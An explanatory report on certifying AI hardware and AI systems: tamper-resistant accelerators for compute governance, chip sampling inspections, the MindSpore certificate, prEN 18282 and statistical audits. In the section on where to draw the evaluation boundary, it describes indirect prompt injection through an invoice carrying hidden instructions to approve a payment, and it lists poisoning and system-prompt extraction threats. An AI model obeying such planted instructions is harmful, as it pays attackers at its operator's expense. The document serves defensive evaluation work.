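The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers this the weakest design against an adversary, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

A laboratory would have to evaluate different things in each design. CNAS's security module resembles the chips that laboratories already certify, but evaluators would also have to show that the accelerator cannot run without the module's authorization. With embedded off-switches, they could study one block closely, but would then have to show that the chip is useless without the logic that the blocks control. A flexHEG processor on the only data path can treat the accelerator as a black box, so evaluators might not need the accelerator's proprietary design, but security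 would depend almost entirely on the enclosure.

None of these designs is close to certification. Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and places on-chip metering under "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but lacks a working prototype. The mechanisms that an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. The ratings are based on a review of a small published literature, not on tests. Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS and flexHEG studies, and Petrie also contributed to the study by O'Gara and colleagues, so agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

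Timing is another problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimated that accelerators with the mechanism built in would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. Equipment added to existing accelerators could be ready sooner, but an attacker might find it easier to disconnect.

### Requirements in the SL5 draft standard

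The most detailed list of security requirements for accelerators comes from a project with a different purpose, which is to help AI companies protect their models from the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with engineers from AI companies and data centres, published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

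The draft requires an accelerator that handles the most sensitive models to have its own root of trust, protected key storage, and remote attestation. The accelerator must be able to block the host server from accessing its memory, even if an attacker has full control of the server. It must also encrypt its links to other accelerators and run only signed code.

Tamper protection has to extend beyond the root of trust to the compute cores and memory, because a model's weights are unencrypted there during computation. A certified root-of-trust chip next to an unprotected processor would not meet the requirement.

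Current products do not meet it either. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area in the server's main processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to control these functions itself. They also note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A vendor that carried such an exclusion into its security target could obtain a valid certificate without any laboratory testing the hardware against physical attacks.

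Under the draft's acquisition and supply-chain controls, contracts must specify the accelerator's security features, and the developer must test them and produce evidence. Before accepting delivery, the buyer assesses a sample to check that memory isolation keeps the host out, attestation produces valid proofs and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Neither these controls nor the underlying NIST text requires an independent evaluation, though the NIST text allows the buyer to use outside assessors. The acceptance checks named in the draft test whether features function and do not include a physical attack on the chip.

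Network encryptors, which protect traffic between facilities, face a stricter rule. Each must use a cryptographic module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher, and every connection needs two encryptors in series, from different suppliers. The draft thus requires outside testing for the encryptors but not for the chips that hold the same data unencrypted.

This may change, because version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and the complete standard will build on existing US government baselines. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether a company's own security officer can credibly certify its buildings.

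The SL5 requirements cannot be applied to AI governance unchanged, because they treat the AI company as the defender. Guards, double-door entrances and a rule that two authorised people must always be present protect the accelerators from outsiders and disloyal employees, but not from the company itself.

### A sketch of an accelerator profile

The following sketch puts these proposals into the form of a protection profile. It is an illustration only and has no official standing.

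The target of evaluation is one accelerator with its memory, root of trust, firmware and encrypted links, plus any enclosure around it. The server's main processor, the operating system, the network and the building belong to the operational environment. The assets are the device's identity key, its firmware, its operation counter and clock, the keys it uses to check licences and updates, and any unencrypted weights and data it holds. The weights belong to the owner, who wants them kept secret, while the regulator cares about the counter. The profile therefore has to protect the weights from outsiders and the counter from the owner.

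In every setting, the accelerator must:

- hold an identity key that no other device shares, and use it to sign reports of its firmware and settings;
- accept only signed firmware, and refuse to return to older versions with known flaws;
- keep the host server out of protected memory;
- authenticate other accelerators before exchanging data with them, and encrypt the exchange;
- keep a count of operations that nobody can lower, including by cutting the power;
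- stop signing reports if its self-checks fail.

The other requirements depend on the owner.

| Setting | Main threats | Assumptions | Physical protection | Vulnerability analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Outsiders and other customers attack through software; the owner makes mistakes | The owner guards the building and follows the guidance | Supplied by the building | AVA_VAN.3 |
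| Covertly adversarial | The owner exploits firmware flaws, or alters some chips and hides it | A register lists every chip, and inspectors can examine any of them | Evidence and notification of tampering (FPT_PHP.2); resistance for the stored keys (FPT_PHP.3) | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Openly adversarial | An owner with a state's resources opens the chips and does not care who knows | Manufacture and the first loading of keys were sound | Resistance for the whole device, which permanently disables itself (FPT_PHP.3) | AVA_VAN.5 |

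All three versions use EAL4, which is still affordable for an existing product line. EAL4 includes vulnerability analysis at level AVA_VAN.3, which is enough for the first version. The second and third versions need a more demanding analysis.

A certificate under the third version would still not justify full confidence, because a state may have more than the "high" attack potential that AVA_VAN.5 represents. Petrie and Aarne believe that nation-state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and say that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because an owner who wants to train a large model in secret has to defeat thousands of devices. If each takes a week of expert work, the hardware may still prevent the training run, even though any single chip can be defeated.

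Updates create another difficulty, because a flexHEG device that installs new firmware every three months would leave its evaluated configuration four times a year. The vendor could reduce the problem by having a laboratory evaluate the processor, enclosure and update mechanism as a platform, and treating each set of rules as an application in a composite evaluation. Someone would still have to assess the rules. Petrie and Aarne list badly specified rules among the ways to cheat, since a developer may be able to arrange a forbidden workload so that even a secure device, applying its rules as written, classifies it as permitted.

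### Why the smartcard profile does not transfer

The smartcard profile already combines physical resistance with AVA_VAN.5, but it is written for a small, self-contained chip. An accelerator differs from such a chip in ways that affect both the protection and the testing.

Heat is the most obvious difference. A smartcard chip produces so little heat that the manufacturer can embed it in plastic. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A protective layer between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. An enclosure around both would have to let air or liquid carry the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall. A laboratory would have to attack these openings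 and joints as well as the chip.

Experience with enclosures of the highest grade is limited. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their protections.

A secure chip also has to detect abnormal voltage, which is difficult at an accelerator's power levels. At around one volt, a chip that draws 1,200 watts takes more than 1,000 amperes, and the current can change sharply as work starts and stops. Sensors would have to distinguish an attack from an ordinary change in load. A missed attack could expose the keys, and a false alarm would destroy the accelerator if it were designed to self-destruct when it detected an attack.

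A smartcard chip also keeps its memory on the same piece of silicon as its processor, whereas an accelerator keeps model weights in high-bandwidth memory, in separate stacks of chips beside the processor. Nvidia lets other companies' devices access this memory directly so that data can move quickly. The profile would have to cover the connections between processor and memory and specify when other devices may use them.

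Besides testing individual accelerators, evaluators would need to test how accelerators authenticate one another. One Nvidia NVL72 rack contains 72 accelerators connected by nine switches. A certificate for one accelerator would not show whether its neighbours were genuine or whether the owner had secretly joined two clusters.

Finally, data-centre staff need access for repairs, whereas a bank replaces a faulty card. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the work stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, staff can remove a faulty unit without opening it. An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design but would fail more often, and a single breach would expose every accelerator inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that nobody needs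 to open the rack after a few failures. Otherwise, the profile would need a procedure for opening and resealing the rack that the owner's staff could not use as cover for tampering.

### From the certified design to the delivered chip

A laboratory evaluates a design and a few samples that the developer supplies, but the buyer receives other chips. The computing magazine ACM Queue describes several ways the delivered hardware may differ from what the laboratory evaluated. An attacker can create a hardware trojan by altering the circuit layout during design or manufacture. A supplier can substitute a counterfeit chip. Someone can also add another chip to the circuit board and leave the certified one intact.

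Site audits and delivery checks in a Common Criteria evaluation reduce these risks, but they examine the developer's procedures rather than each finished chip. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who modifies a chip during manufacture can install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. The US Defense Department has run programmes for trusted manufacturing and for measuring confidence in commercial chips, but the National Academies found that the department lacked a comprehensive approach and that leading chipmakers no longer sought its business.

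A buyer or inspector can take a random sample of the delivered chips. If a fraction *p* of a large shipment has been altered, the probability that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are altered, inspecting a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that inspection detects every altered chip in the sample. If it detects each one only with probability *d*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *pd*)³⁰⁰, where *p* is the share of chips altered.

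| Share of chips altered | Altered chips that inspection recognises | Sample size | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 300 | 95% |
| 1% | Half | 300 | 78% |
| 1% | One in ten | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | All | 3,000 | 95% |

Recognizing tampering is the harder part. An inspector can see an extra chip on a circuit board with an X-ray, but may need to take a processor apart and image it layer by layer to find a small change in its circuits. This destroys the sample, and the inspector also needs a trustworthy reference to compare it with. If an attacker altered the design before the factory made any chips, every chip will match the reference, so sampling won't reveal the change.

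The appropriate sample size depends on how many altered chips would matter. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days. If that many chips were altered in a fleet of 200,000, they would make up about 1% of it, and a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. In a fleet of a million, they would make up about 0.2%, and an inspector would need to examine about 1,460 chips for the same chance.

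The sample must also come from the whole fleet. Petrie and Aarne note that an owner could report a few tampered devices as lost or otherwise unavailable. Inspectors who choose at random from the remaining devices would then find nothing wrong. CNAS therefore combines inspections with a way to track who owns each data-centre chip.

### Certificates between rival states

China does not belong to the international recognition arrangement, and even members do not have to accept one another's high-level certificates. The US and China would therefore have no formal obligation to accept each other's certificates for AI accelerators.

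A dispute in 2025 showed that a manufacturer's assurance can do little to resolve doubts about its chips. In July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argued in August that building them in would help hackers.

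A Common Criteria certificate could not have proved Nvidia right, because evaluators can confirm that the functions in a security target work and search for weaknesses, but they cannot show that a proprietary chip with tens of billions of transistors contains no hidden function. The proposals described above make this harder, since a licence that stops a chip from working is a kill switch to an owner who does not control the licence. CNAS argues that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor backdoors, but a rival state would want to verify that for itself.

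Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on a similar problem. An inspector who measures a warhead needs to know that the detector gives accurate readings, while the host country needs to know that the detector does not reveal the warhead's design. In this field, "certification" means the host's check that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets, and "authentication" means the inspector's check that it works as agreed. Both sides examine the same equipment, so neither has to accept the other's verdict. They can also build several identical units and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take away and dismantle.

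Two states could adapt this practice to accelerators. Each would draw chips at random from the same shipment and examine them in its own laboratory, and they would agree to rely on the remaining chips only if both were satisfied. Random selection would make it risky for either side to prepare a few clean units for inspection, but it would not help a state that lacks the equipment to recognise an alteration.

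Open designs would make such examinations easier. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor's design and firmware to be open source, so that every party can audit them and chip owners can compile the firmware themselves. A small open processor would also be easier to understand than a whole accelerator.

Publishing a design does not prove that a factory built it, so the states would still need to examine finished chips. The accelerator would probably remain proprietary, and its maker could have hidden something in it. Openness may also help attackers. When evaluators score the difficulty of an attack, a public design earns no points for the product knowledge required, so the designers would need stronger protection to reach the same score. Supporters can reply that a state's intelligence service may obtain secret designs anyway, and that outside researchers are more likely to find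 flaws in public ones.

A joint laboratory, in which engineers from both states work on the same samples, would let each side watch the other's tests and settle some disagreements on the spot. But an engineer who learns to break an accelerator in order to evaluate it also learns to attack accelerators in use. Each government would have a reason to withhold its best attacks, which would make a joint finding of "no exploitable vulnerability" less convincing. The manufacturer would have to trust a foreign state with its designs, and its own government's export rules might forbid sharing them.

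*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a design meant to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. The design adds monitoring equipment to existing AI hardware and keeps confidential data inside the monitored facility. Guards and inspectors make sure the equipment is wired correctly, but they do not have to examine the silicon in depth. The system also uses seals and signing keys but does not depend on them alone.

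*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, part of the same work, argues that a state which has joined an agreement will want to keep any cheating secret. Such a state has reason not to cheat if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be only slightly larger than the gain, but at 26% it has to be almost four times as large.

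Under this approach, the two states would check the monitoring equipment and the site instead of certifying every accelerator. They would have to allow inspectors into their data centres throughout the agreement, which a government might find harder to accept than a mechanism inside a chip. The deterrent also fails if a state no longer cares about being caught, because it could expel the inspectors and keep using the accelerators. A self-disabling enclosure is meant to prevent this.

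## Design studies for a protection profile covering AI systems

AI systems have no protection profile comparable to the one established years ago for security chips. The closest attempts are a profile that its developers described in a 2026 conference programme, a draft European standard, an Austrian audit catalogue and a Common Criteria certificate for an AI software toolkit. They differ mainly in what counts as the product.

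### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to process claims. Customers upload invoices, the model reads them, and a payment tool sends the money. An attacker uploads an invoice containing hidden instructions to approve the claim. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft AI cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, calls this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instructions in data that the system processes later. What the insurer could learn about this attack from a certificate depends on the target of evaluation.

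The smallest target is the file of weights, the numbers that training produces. The vendor can identify this file by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A laboratory could examine the developer's records of the data and code used to produce the file, and how customers receive it. But weights do nothing until software runs them, so a certificate for the file alone could support few claims about behaviour and none about the insurer's invoices.

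If the target also includes the serving software, which loads the weights and passes requests to the model, the laboratory has interfaces to test. The vendor could claim that the server accepts only signed weights, keeps customers' sessions separate and filters out hidden instructions. Evaluators could submit thousands of invoices containing hidden instructions and count how many get past the filter. They would not test whether such an invoice leads to a payment, because the payment tool would belong to the operational environment.

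If the target covers the whole application, including the payment tool, the vendor could claim that the application pays no customer more than €500 a month without a clerk's approval. Ordinary software can enforce this rule whatever the model outputs, so evaluators can test it in the usual way. The insurer would learn more from this claim than from a figure for the filter, although an attacker could still steal smaller sums.

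| Target of evaluation | Claims a laboratory could examine | Left to the operational environment | Changes that create a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Identity of the file, development records, delivery | Everything that happens when the model runs | Any retraining or fine-tuning |
| Model and serving software | Access control, separation of customers, input filters, protection of the weights | Tools, connected data, staff decisions | New weights, a new system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), new server code |
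| Whole application | Limits on what the application can do, including through its tools | The building, the network, staff conduct | All of the above, plus a new tool or data source |

The widest boundary is also the hardest to evaluate. Patel warns that a boundary drawn too broadly commits the vendor to supplying design evidence and test access for components it does not control, and that the evaluation stalls because nobody can produce the evidence. For example, an insurer that rents its model from another company over the internet could not supply the model's design documents and might not know when the weights changed.

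In a composite evaluation, one laboratory could evaluate the model and its server as a platform, and another could evaluate the insurer's application that runs on it. However, companies often fine-tune models, which changes the weights and takes the platform out of its evaluated configuration. A card manufacturer that writes software for a certified chip, by contrast, leaves the chip's circuits unchanged.

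### The MindSpore certificate

A Common Criteria certificate for AI software has existed since 2022. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) describes the product as an open-source framework for training and running deep-learning models. The target of evaluation combines MindSpore 1.2.0 with MindArmour 1.2.1, which contains tools for attacking and defending models, and MindInsight 1.2.0, which displays training progress. Huawei claimed EAL2 with one addition, a procedure for reporting flaws, and did not use a protection profile.

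SGS Brightsight, the laboratory that evaluated Google's H1D3 chip, also evaluated MindSpore, and TÜV Rheinland Nederland certified it in April 2022. The sec-certs database lists the certificate as valid until 4 April 2027. According to MindSpore's announcement, it is the first Common Criteria certificate for an AI framework.

The evaluation covers two narrow uses of MindSpore, both in computer vision. A developer can generate images that look normal to a person but that a model misclassifies, or retrain a model to withstand such images. Huawei says the evaluation focuses on these general methods, not on individual models. The security target excludes ordinary training and ordinary use of a trained model. A company that trains a language model with MindSpore therefore gets no assurance from the certificate about the training, the model or its answers.

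Evasion, meaning the use of manipulated images to cause misclassification, is the only threat in the security target. Three assumptions exclude much of what else could go wrong:

- The computers are configured securely, so an attacker has no physical or logical access to stored or transmitted assets.
- The application's developer uses MindArmour properly, trains on trusted data and checks the format of inputs.
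- The developer does not use the retraining function while the model is in service.

The first assumption excludes model theft from the evaluation, and the second excludes poisoned training data. MindArmour also has modules for protecting the privacy of training data, but the security target contains no functional requirement for them.

Patel finds it unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should specify. The Common Criteria catalogue had no suitable requirements, so Huawei had to answer that question itself and wrote a new class called FAI. Each FAI requirement specifies an attack, a type of neural network, a set of images and the accuracy the model must keep. The figures below come from two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The attacks change each pixel slightly, in one step or five.

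| Network and images | Attack | Accuracy on normal images before hardening | Accuracy under attack before hardening | Accuracy under attack after hardening | Pass mark under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, MNIST | Five steps | 98.73% | 11.52% | 93.93% | 75.14% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | One step | 94.93% | 15.98% | 60.41% | 48.33% |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | Five steps | 94.93% | 0.00% | 43.55% | 34.84% |

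Huawei set each pass mark at about 80% of the accuracy it had measured in its own tests. In the last row, MindArmour meets the requirement for attacked images even if the hardened model misclassifies almost two-thirds of them. The model must also keep an accuracy of more than 66.79% on normal images. Huawei measured 83.49%, which was 11 percentage points lower than before hardening.

*Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) reports that the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and tried its manipulated images on other models. For penetration testing, they attacked the protected models with images generated by other AI frameworks. They spent six weeks on testing and found no vulnerability exploitable by an attacker with basic attack potential, the level that EAL2 requires.

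Brown and colleagues' report describes the product as conforming to Part 2 of the Common Criteria, but Huawei describes its claim in the security target as "Part 2 extended", the term for a security target with functional requirements from outside the standard's catalogue. Huawei's description is the accurate one, because all the functional requirements in the security target are defined there rather than taken from the catalogue.

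These requirements are precise enough for another laboratory to repeat the tests. But developers cannot infer much from the results about other networks, other sets of images or stronger attacks.

### A profile for any machine-learning system

*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026) describes a different approach, a modular protection profile that does not depend on the type of model. It is the abstract of a talk scheduled for 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome. The Common Criteria allows a base profile with add-on modules, so the base could hold requirements for all machine-learning systems and a module could cover language models, for example.

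According to the abstract, current practice concentrates on exploiting the model itself. The presenters propose ordinary vulnerability analysis and penetration testing of AI-specific assets, which they take from prEN 18282. At the insurer, a tester might try to alter the training data, replace the weights file or find the system prompt in a server log. Laboratories already have the skills for this and can score the attacks by attack potential.

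The doctored invoice would be a harder case for this method because the attacker uses the normal upload page without breaking into anything. The profile would need separate requirements for manipulated inputs, or the evaluation could miss the attack. The abstract does not set out the profile's threats, functional requirements or assumed attacker, and it names no product evaluated against the profile. The presenters' view that the method gives a "solid" evaluation therefore still needs evidence from a completed one.

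The draft standard, which CEN-CENELEC wrote to support Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, is more specific about threats. It has a binding annex on AI-specific assets. Its definitions list training data, model parameters, system prompts and embedded instructions among the things an attacker may want to extract.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Type of testing |
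|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates training data, or data that the system retrieves in use | Poisoning resistance |
| Model poisoning | Manipulates pre-trained components that the developer builds on | Poisoning resistance |
| Model evasion | Crafts inputs that make the model err | Adversarial testing, with stated assumptions about the attacker's knowledge |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts or infers training data, parameters or system prompts | Confidentiality |
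| Exploitation of model flaws | Uses weaknesses in the model or algorithm | Model or algorithm exploitation |

The draft groups countermeasures for each threat by whether they prevent an attack, detect it, respond to it, resolve it or limit its effects. A separate clause covers threats to generative models, including language models. The draft also provides for red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers and can combine several methods.

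Turning this material into a protection profile would take considerable work. Under prEN 18282, a provider first determines the circumstances in which its system operates, then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and selects measures to match. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Two systems could therefore follow the standard and have quite different protections. Exact conformance to a profile would not let providers choose their measures in this way.

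The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity, such as the protection of servers, networks and user accounts, for which CEN-CENELEC expects providers to apply other standards. A profile based only on the draft would have to assume that these protections work, as Huawei did for MindSpore. The evaluation would then not cover an attacker who steals the weights through a badly configured server. The presenters' use of traditional penetration testing could help to cover such attacks if the profile includes the server in the target of evaluation.

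The text may still change. The draft was open for public comment until 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's catalogue entry, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and CEN-CENELEC warns that nobody may call it a European Standard yet.

### Certifying performance over a defined domain

Security evaluators test whether an attacker can make a system fail. Buyers also want to know how often a system fails without an attacker, and the Austrian testing company TÜV Austria has developed a method for measuring this. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the company's first catalogue, developed with the Johannes Kepler University Linz. It covered only low-risk applications of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers.

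TÜV Austria has since audited several systems in production and extended the catalogue. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the current version, which covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. Its central idea, "functional trustworthiness", requires:

- a precise statistical definition of the application domain, meaning the situations in which the system will work;
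- minimum performance requirements, set according to the risk;
- a statistical test of those requirements on independent samples from the domain.

The domain has to be statistical because a model's error rate depends on how often it meets each kind of input. Schweighofer and colleagues express the expected loss of a model *f*, which they call its risk, as

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx.

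Here *x* is an input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the penalty for a wrong prediction. The term p(x) describes how common each input is. If p(x) changes, the risk can change even though the model stays the same.

In an invented example, a factory system inspects metal parts by camera and may miss at most 1% of cracked parts. It misses 0.5% of cracked matt parts and 5% of cracked polished ones. If 90% of cracked parts are matt, it misses 0.95% overall and meets the requirement. If a new order raises the polished share of cracked parts to 40%, it misses 2.3% and no longer meets the requirement. The factory could learn little about the system's performance on the second mix from a certificate based on the first.

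A system meets the 1% limit at 95% confidence if it catches the cracks in 299 out of 299 independently drawn parts, by the same calculation as for chip inspections. With 1,000 parts, it can miss up to four and still meet the limit.

Testing several groups separately requires larger samples. If the factory makes 20 types of part and the system is exactly at the 1% limit for each, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least one of the 20 tests by luck when each test uses 299 cracked parts. Schweighofer and colleagues discuss this multiple comparison problem. One simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 20 tests. The factory would then need 597 cracked parts of each type, or almost 12,000 in total, and cracked parts may be rare.

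Unlike a Common Criteria evaluation, this method measures a failure rate for the specific application, with a known statistical confidence. TÜV Austria also examines the development team's competence, the collection of data and the monitoring of the system in use. But the result depends on the quality of the domain definition and the samples. Problems found by auditors included poorly defined domains, neglected biases, missing controls for changes in the data, and data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the developer's training process. Leakage can happen when a developer copies rare images to balance a data set before dividing it, so that identical images end up in both training and test data.

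Drawing a representative sample is feasible for a camera over a production line but much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can specify in advance how often users will ask each kind of question. The method also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did during the test.

An attacker violates the sampling assumption by choosing the inputs most likely to cause an error. According to Huawei's figures, the unhardened ResNet50 correctly classified 94.93% of normal CIFAR-10 images but none of those altered by the five-step attack. A statistical test on normal images would have produced the 94.93% figure, however large the sample.

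Schweighofer and colleagues include TÜV Austria staff and members of a joint venture that offers audits based on the catalogue, so their account comes partly from people who sell the service. They acknowledge open problems with robustness, fairness and supervising systems after certification.

### Products that do not stay still

All these approaches have to identify which version was examined, and this is difficult for AI systems. Under continuous delivery, a vendor may release software weekly or daily, so, as Patel points out, an evaluation lasting months certifies a build that is long out of date when the certificate arrives. Customers of a cloud service also have no evaluated configuration to set up, because the vendor runs the only installation and keeps changing it.

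Learned components are also harder to evaluate because evaluators normally work through lists, such as a router's encryption algorithms. A model has no such list of behaviours, and nobody can specify its typical failures in advance, so they have to be discovered. Changing the weights also creates a new version of the model, even if the surrounding code stays the same.

Patel discusses two possible remedies. An authority could certify the process that produces the builds and have a laboratory examine a sample of them. For an AI system, that process would include the choice of training data and the checks before each release. The certificate would then give less direct assurance about the version in use, because the laboratory might never have examined it.

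The authority could instead certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. At the insurer, the core might include the payment limit, the access controls and the check on signed weights, and exclude the model. This would suit claims that hold whatever the model does, but the certificate would not cover the quality of the model's decisions. Patel says neither remedy exists yet in a form a certification scheme could use.

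The difficulty is smaller for a company that downloads a model and keeps the same weights for a year. A laboratory could evaluate that fixed version, although the company would still have to decide what to do when someone discovered a new attack. TÜV Austria's catalogue requires monitoring after certification and addresses continuous retraining, and prEN 18282 specifies points in the life cycle that trigger new tests. These provisions set out when the provider should check the system again, but do not by themselves extend an old certificate to a new model.

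### What a cybersecurity certificate counts for under the AI Act

European law gives providers a reason to seek a security certificate for an AI system. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Under Article 42(2), a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, the 2019 law that is also the basis for EUCC. The EU must have published the scheme's reference in the Official Journal. Where a scheme allows it, a manufacturer can instead issue its own statement of conformity, which has the same effect.

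The presumption applies only as far as the certificate or statement covers the requirements. Article 15(5) calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. An EUCC certificate for an application's access controls would help the application's provider show compliance with the requirements those controls address, but the provider would still need other evidence for its defences against poisoned training data.

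The MindSpore certificate would not qualify, because it comes from the Dutch national scheme and covers a development toolkit, not a high-risk AI system. If Huawei obtained an EUCC certificate with the same security target, it would still not cover a company's high-risk system that uses MindSpore. Even a certificate for the company's own system with equivalent claims would address only evasion and assume that the training data is trusted.

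The presumption does not cover accuracy or robustness, the other subjects of Article 15. The factory's inspection system could be very well protected against intruders and still miss too many cracks, so its provider would need performance evidence of the kind TÜV Austria collects. Article 42(2) does not cover the Act's rules on data governance or human oversight either, and a certificate for a company's management system does not trigger the presumption.

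A provider can also gain a presumption of conformity by following a harmonised standard, a European standard whose reference the EU has published for this purpose. If prEN 18282 reaches that status, a provider could gain the presumption by following it, without a Common Criteria certificate. The proposed protection profile would then have to offer something more to justify its cost, most plausibly an independent laboratory's attempt to break the system.

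## Flaws found in certified products

A Common Criteria certificate improves on a vendor's own word mainly because an independent laboratory has tried to break the product. Vendors have obtained these certificates for more than 25 years, so researchers can check how often certified products later turned out to have flaws. The evidence consists of one large statistical study and several well-documented cases. A flaw counts against the evaluation only if it lies in something the laboratory had to examine. If the security target left out the flawed function, the certificate is still accurate, but it covers less than the buyer may have assumed.

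### Matching certificates to known vulnerabilities

The statistical study is *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), by the Masaryk University researchers who built the database of the same name. It collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official Common Criteria portal and compared them with the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws and the products and versions each one affects.

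The two collections share no product identifier, so the researchers wrote software that compares names. For each certificate, it looks for a database entry with the same vendor and a compatible version number. A certified version 5.1.2 can match an entry for version 5.1, because a flaw in 5.1 probably affects 5.1.2 too. The software then counts the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one product name into the other. If the names are close enough, it assigns every flaw listed for that entry to the certificate.

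Two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand. They judged 89% of the matches correct, and 81 of the certificates had no wrong matches. The 89% measures precision, not how many genuine matches the software missed. The software found a product entry for only 684 certificates, or 13%, so the lack of a match for the others is weak evidence that they had no flaws.

Janovsky and colleagues call their count a lower bound because not every flaw enters the database. But their method also treats the whole product as the target of evaluation. The count is therefore probably too low for whole products, but could be too high for the parts that laboratories examined.

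The researchers left smartcards out of most of the analysis. The smartcard industry does not use the public database as its main channel for reporting flaws, and the software found only two distinct flaws in smartcards, affecting 23 certificates. Smartcards and similar devices account for 32% of all certificates and 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024). The statistics therefore leave out most of the products that resemble a root-of-trust chip.

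### How many certified products had flaws

The software matched at least one flaw to 88 active certificates (about 5% of the total) and 274 archived ones (about 7%). Excluding smartcards, the share is closer to 10%.

The products covered by the 362 affected certificates had 3,114 flaws in total. The most common types were buffer overflows (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for it), poor input checking, and exposure of sensitive information. The mix of flaw types was similar to that in open-source software, so certification had not visibly removed any common type of programming error.

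About 59% of the flaws became public after the product's certification and 41% before it. Neither figure measures the laboratories' failures directly. A vendor may have patched an older flaw before the evaluation, but the public documents do not list the patches in the certified version. A flaw published later may lie in a part the laboratory did not examine or depend on an attack nobody knew about at the time. In about 40% of cases, a flaw became public while the certificate was still valid.

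Vendors and authorities seldom seem to withdraw a certificate because of a published flaw. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, a sign of early withdrawal, and only two had a matching flaw.

### Assurance levels and severity

If more thorough evaluation makes a product safer, products certified at higher levels should have fewer or less serious flaws. The researchers tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. They counted only flaws published while the certificate was valid, and measured severity by the average score on the standard ten-point scale.

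| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Flaw remediation | +0.06 | +0.14 |

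A product's level is almost unrelated to its number of flaws, but products at higher levels tend to have less severe ones. The link with severity is better described as moderate, though Janovsky and colleagues call it strong. Squaring the correlation coefficients shows that the EAL ranking shares only about 8% of its variation with the severity ranking, and the AVA_VAN ranking about 12%.

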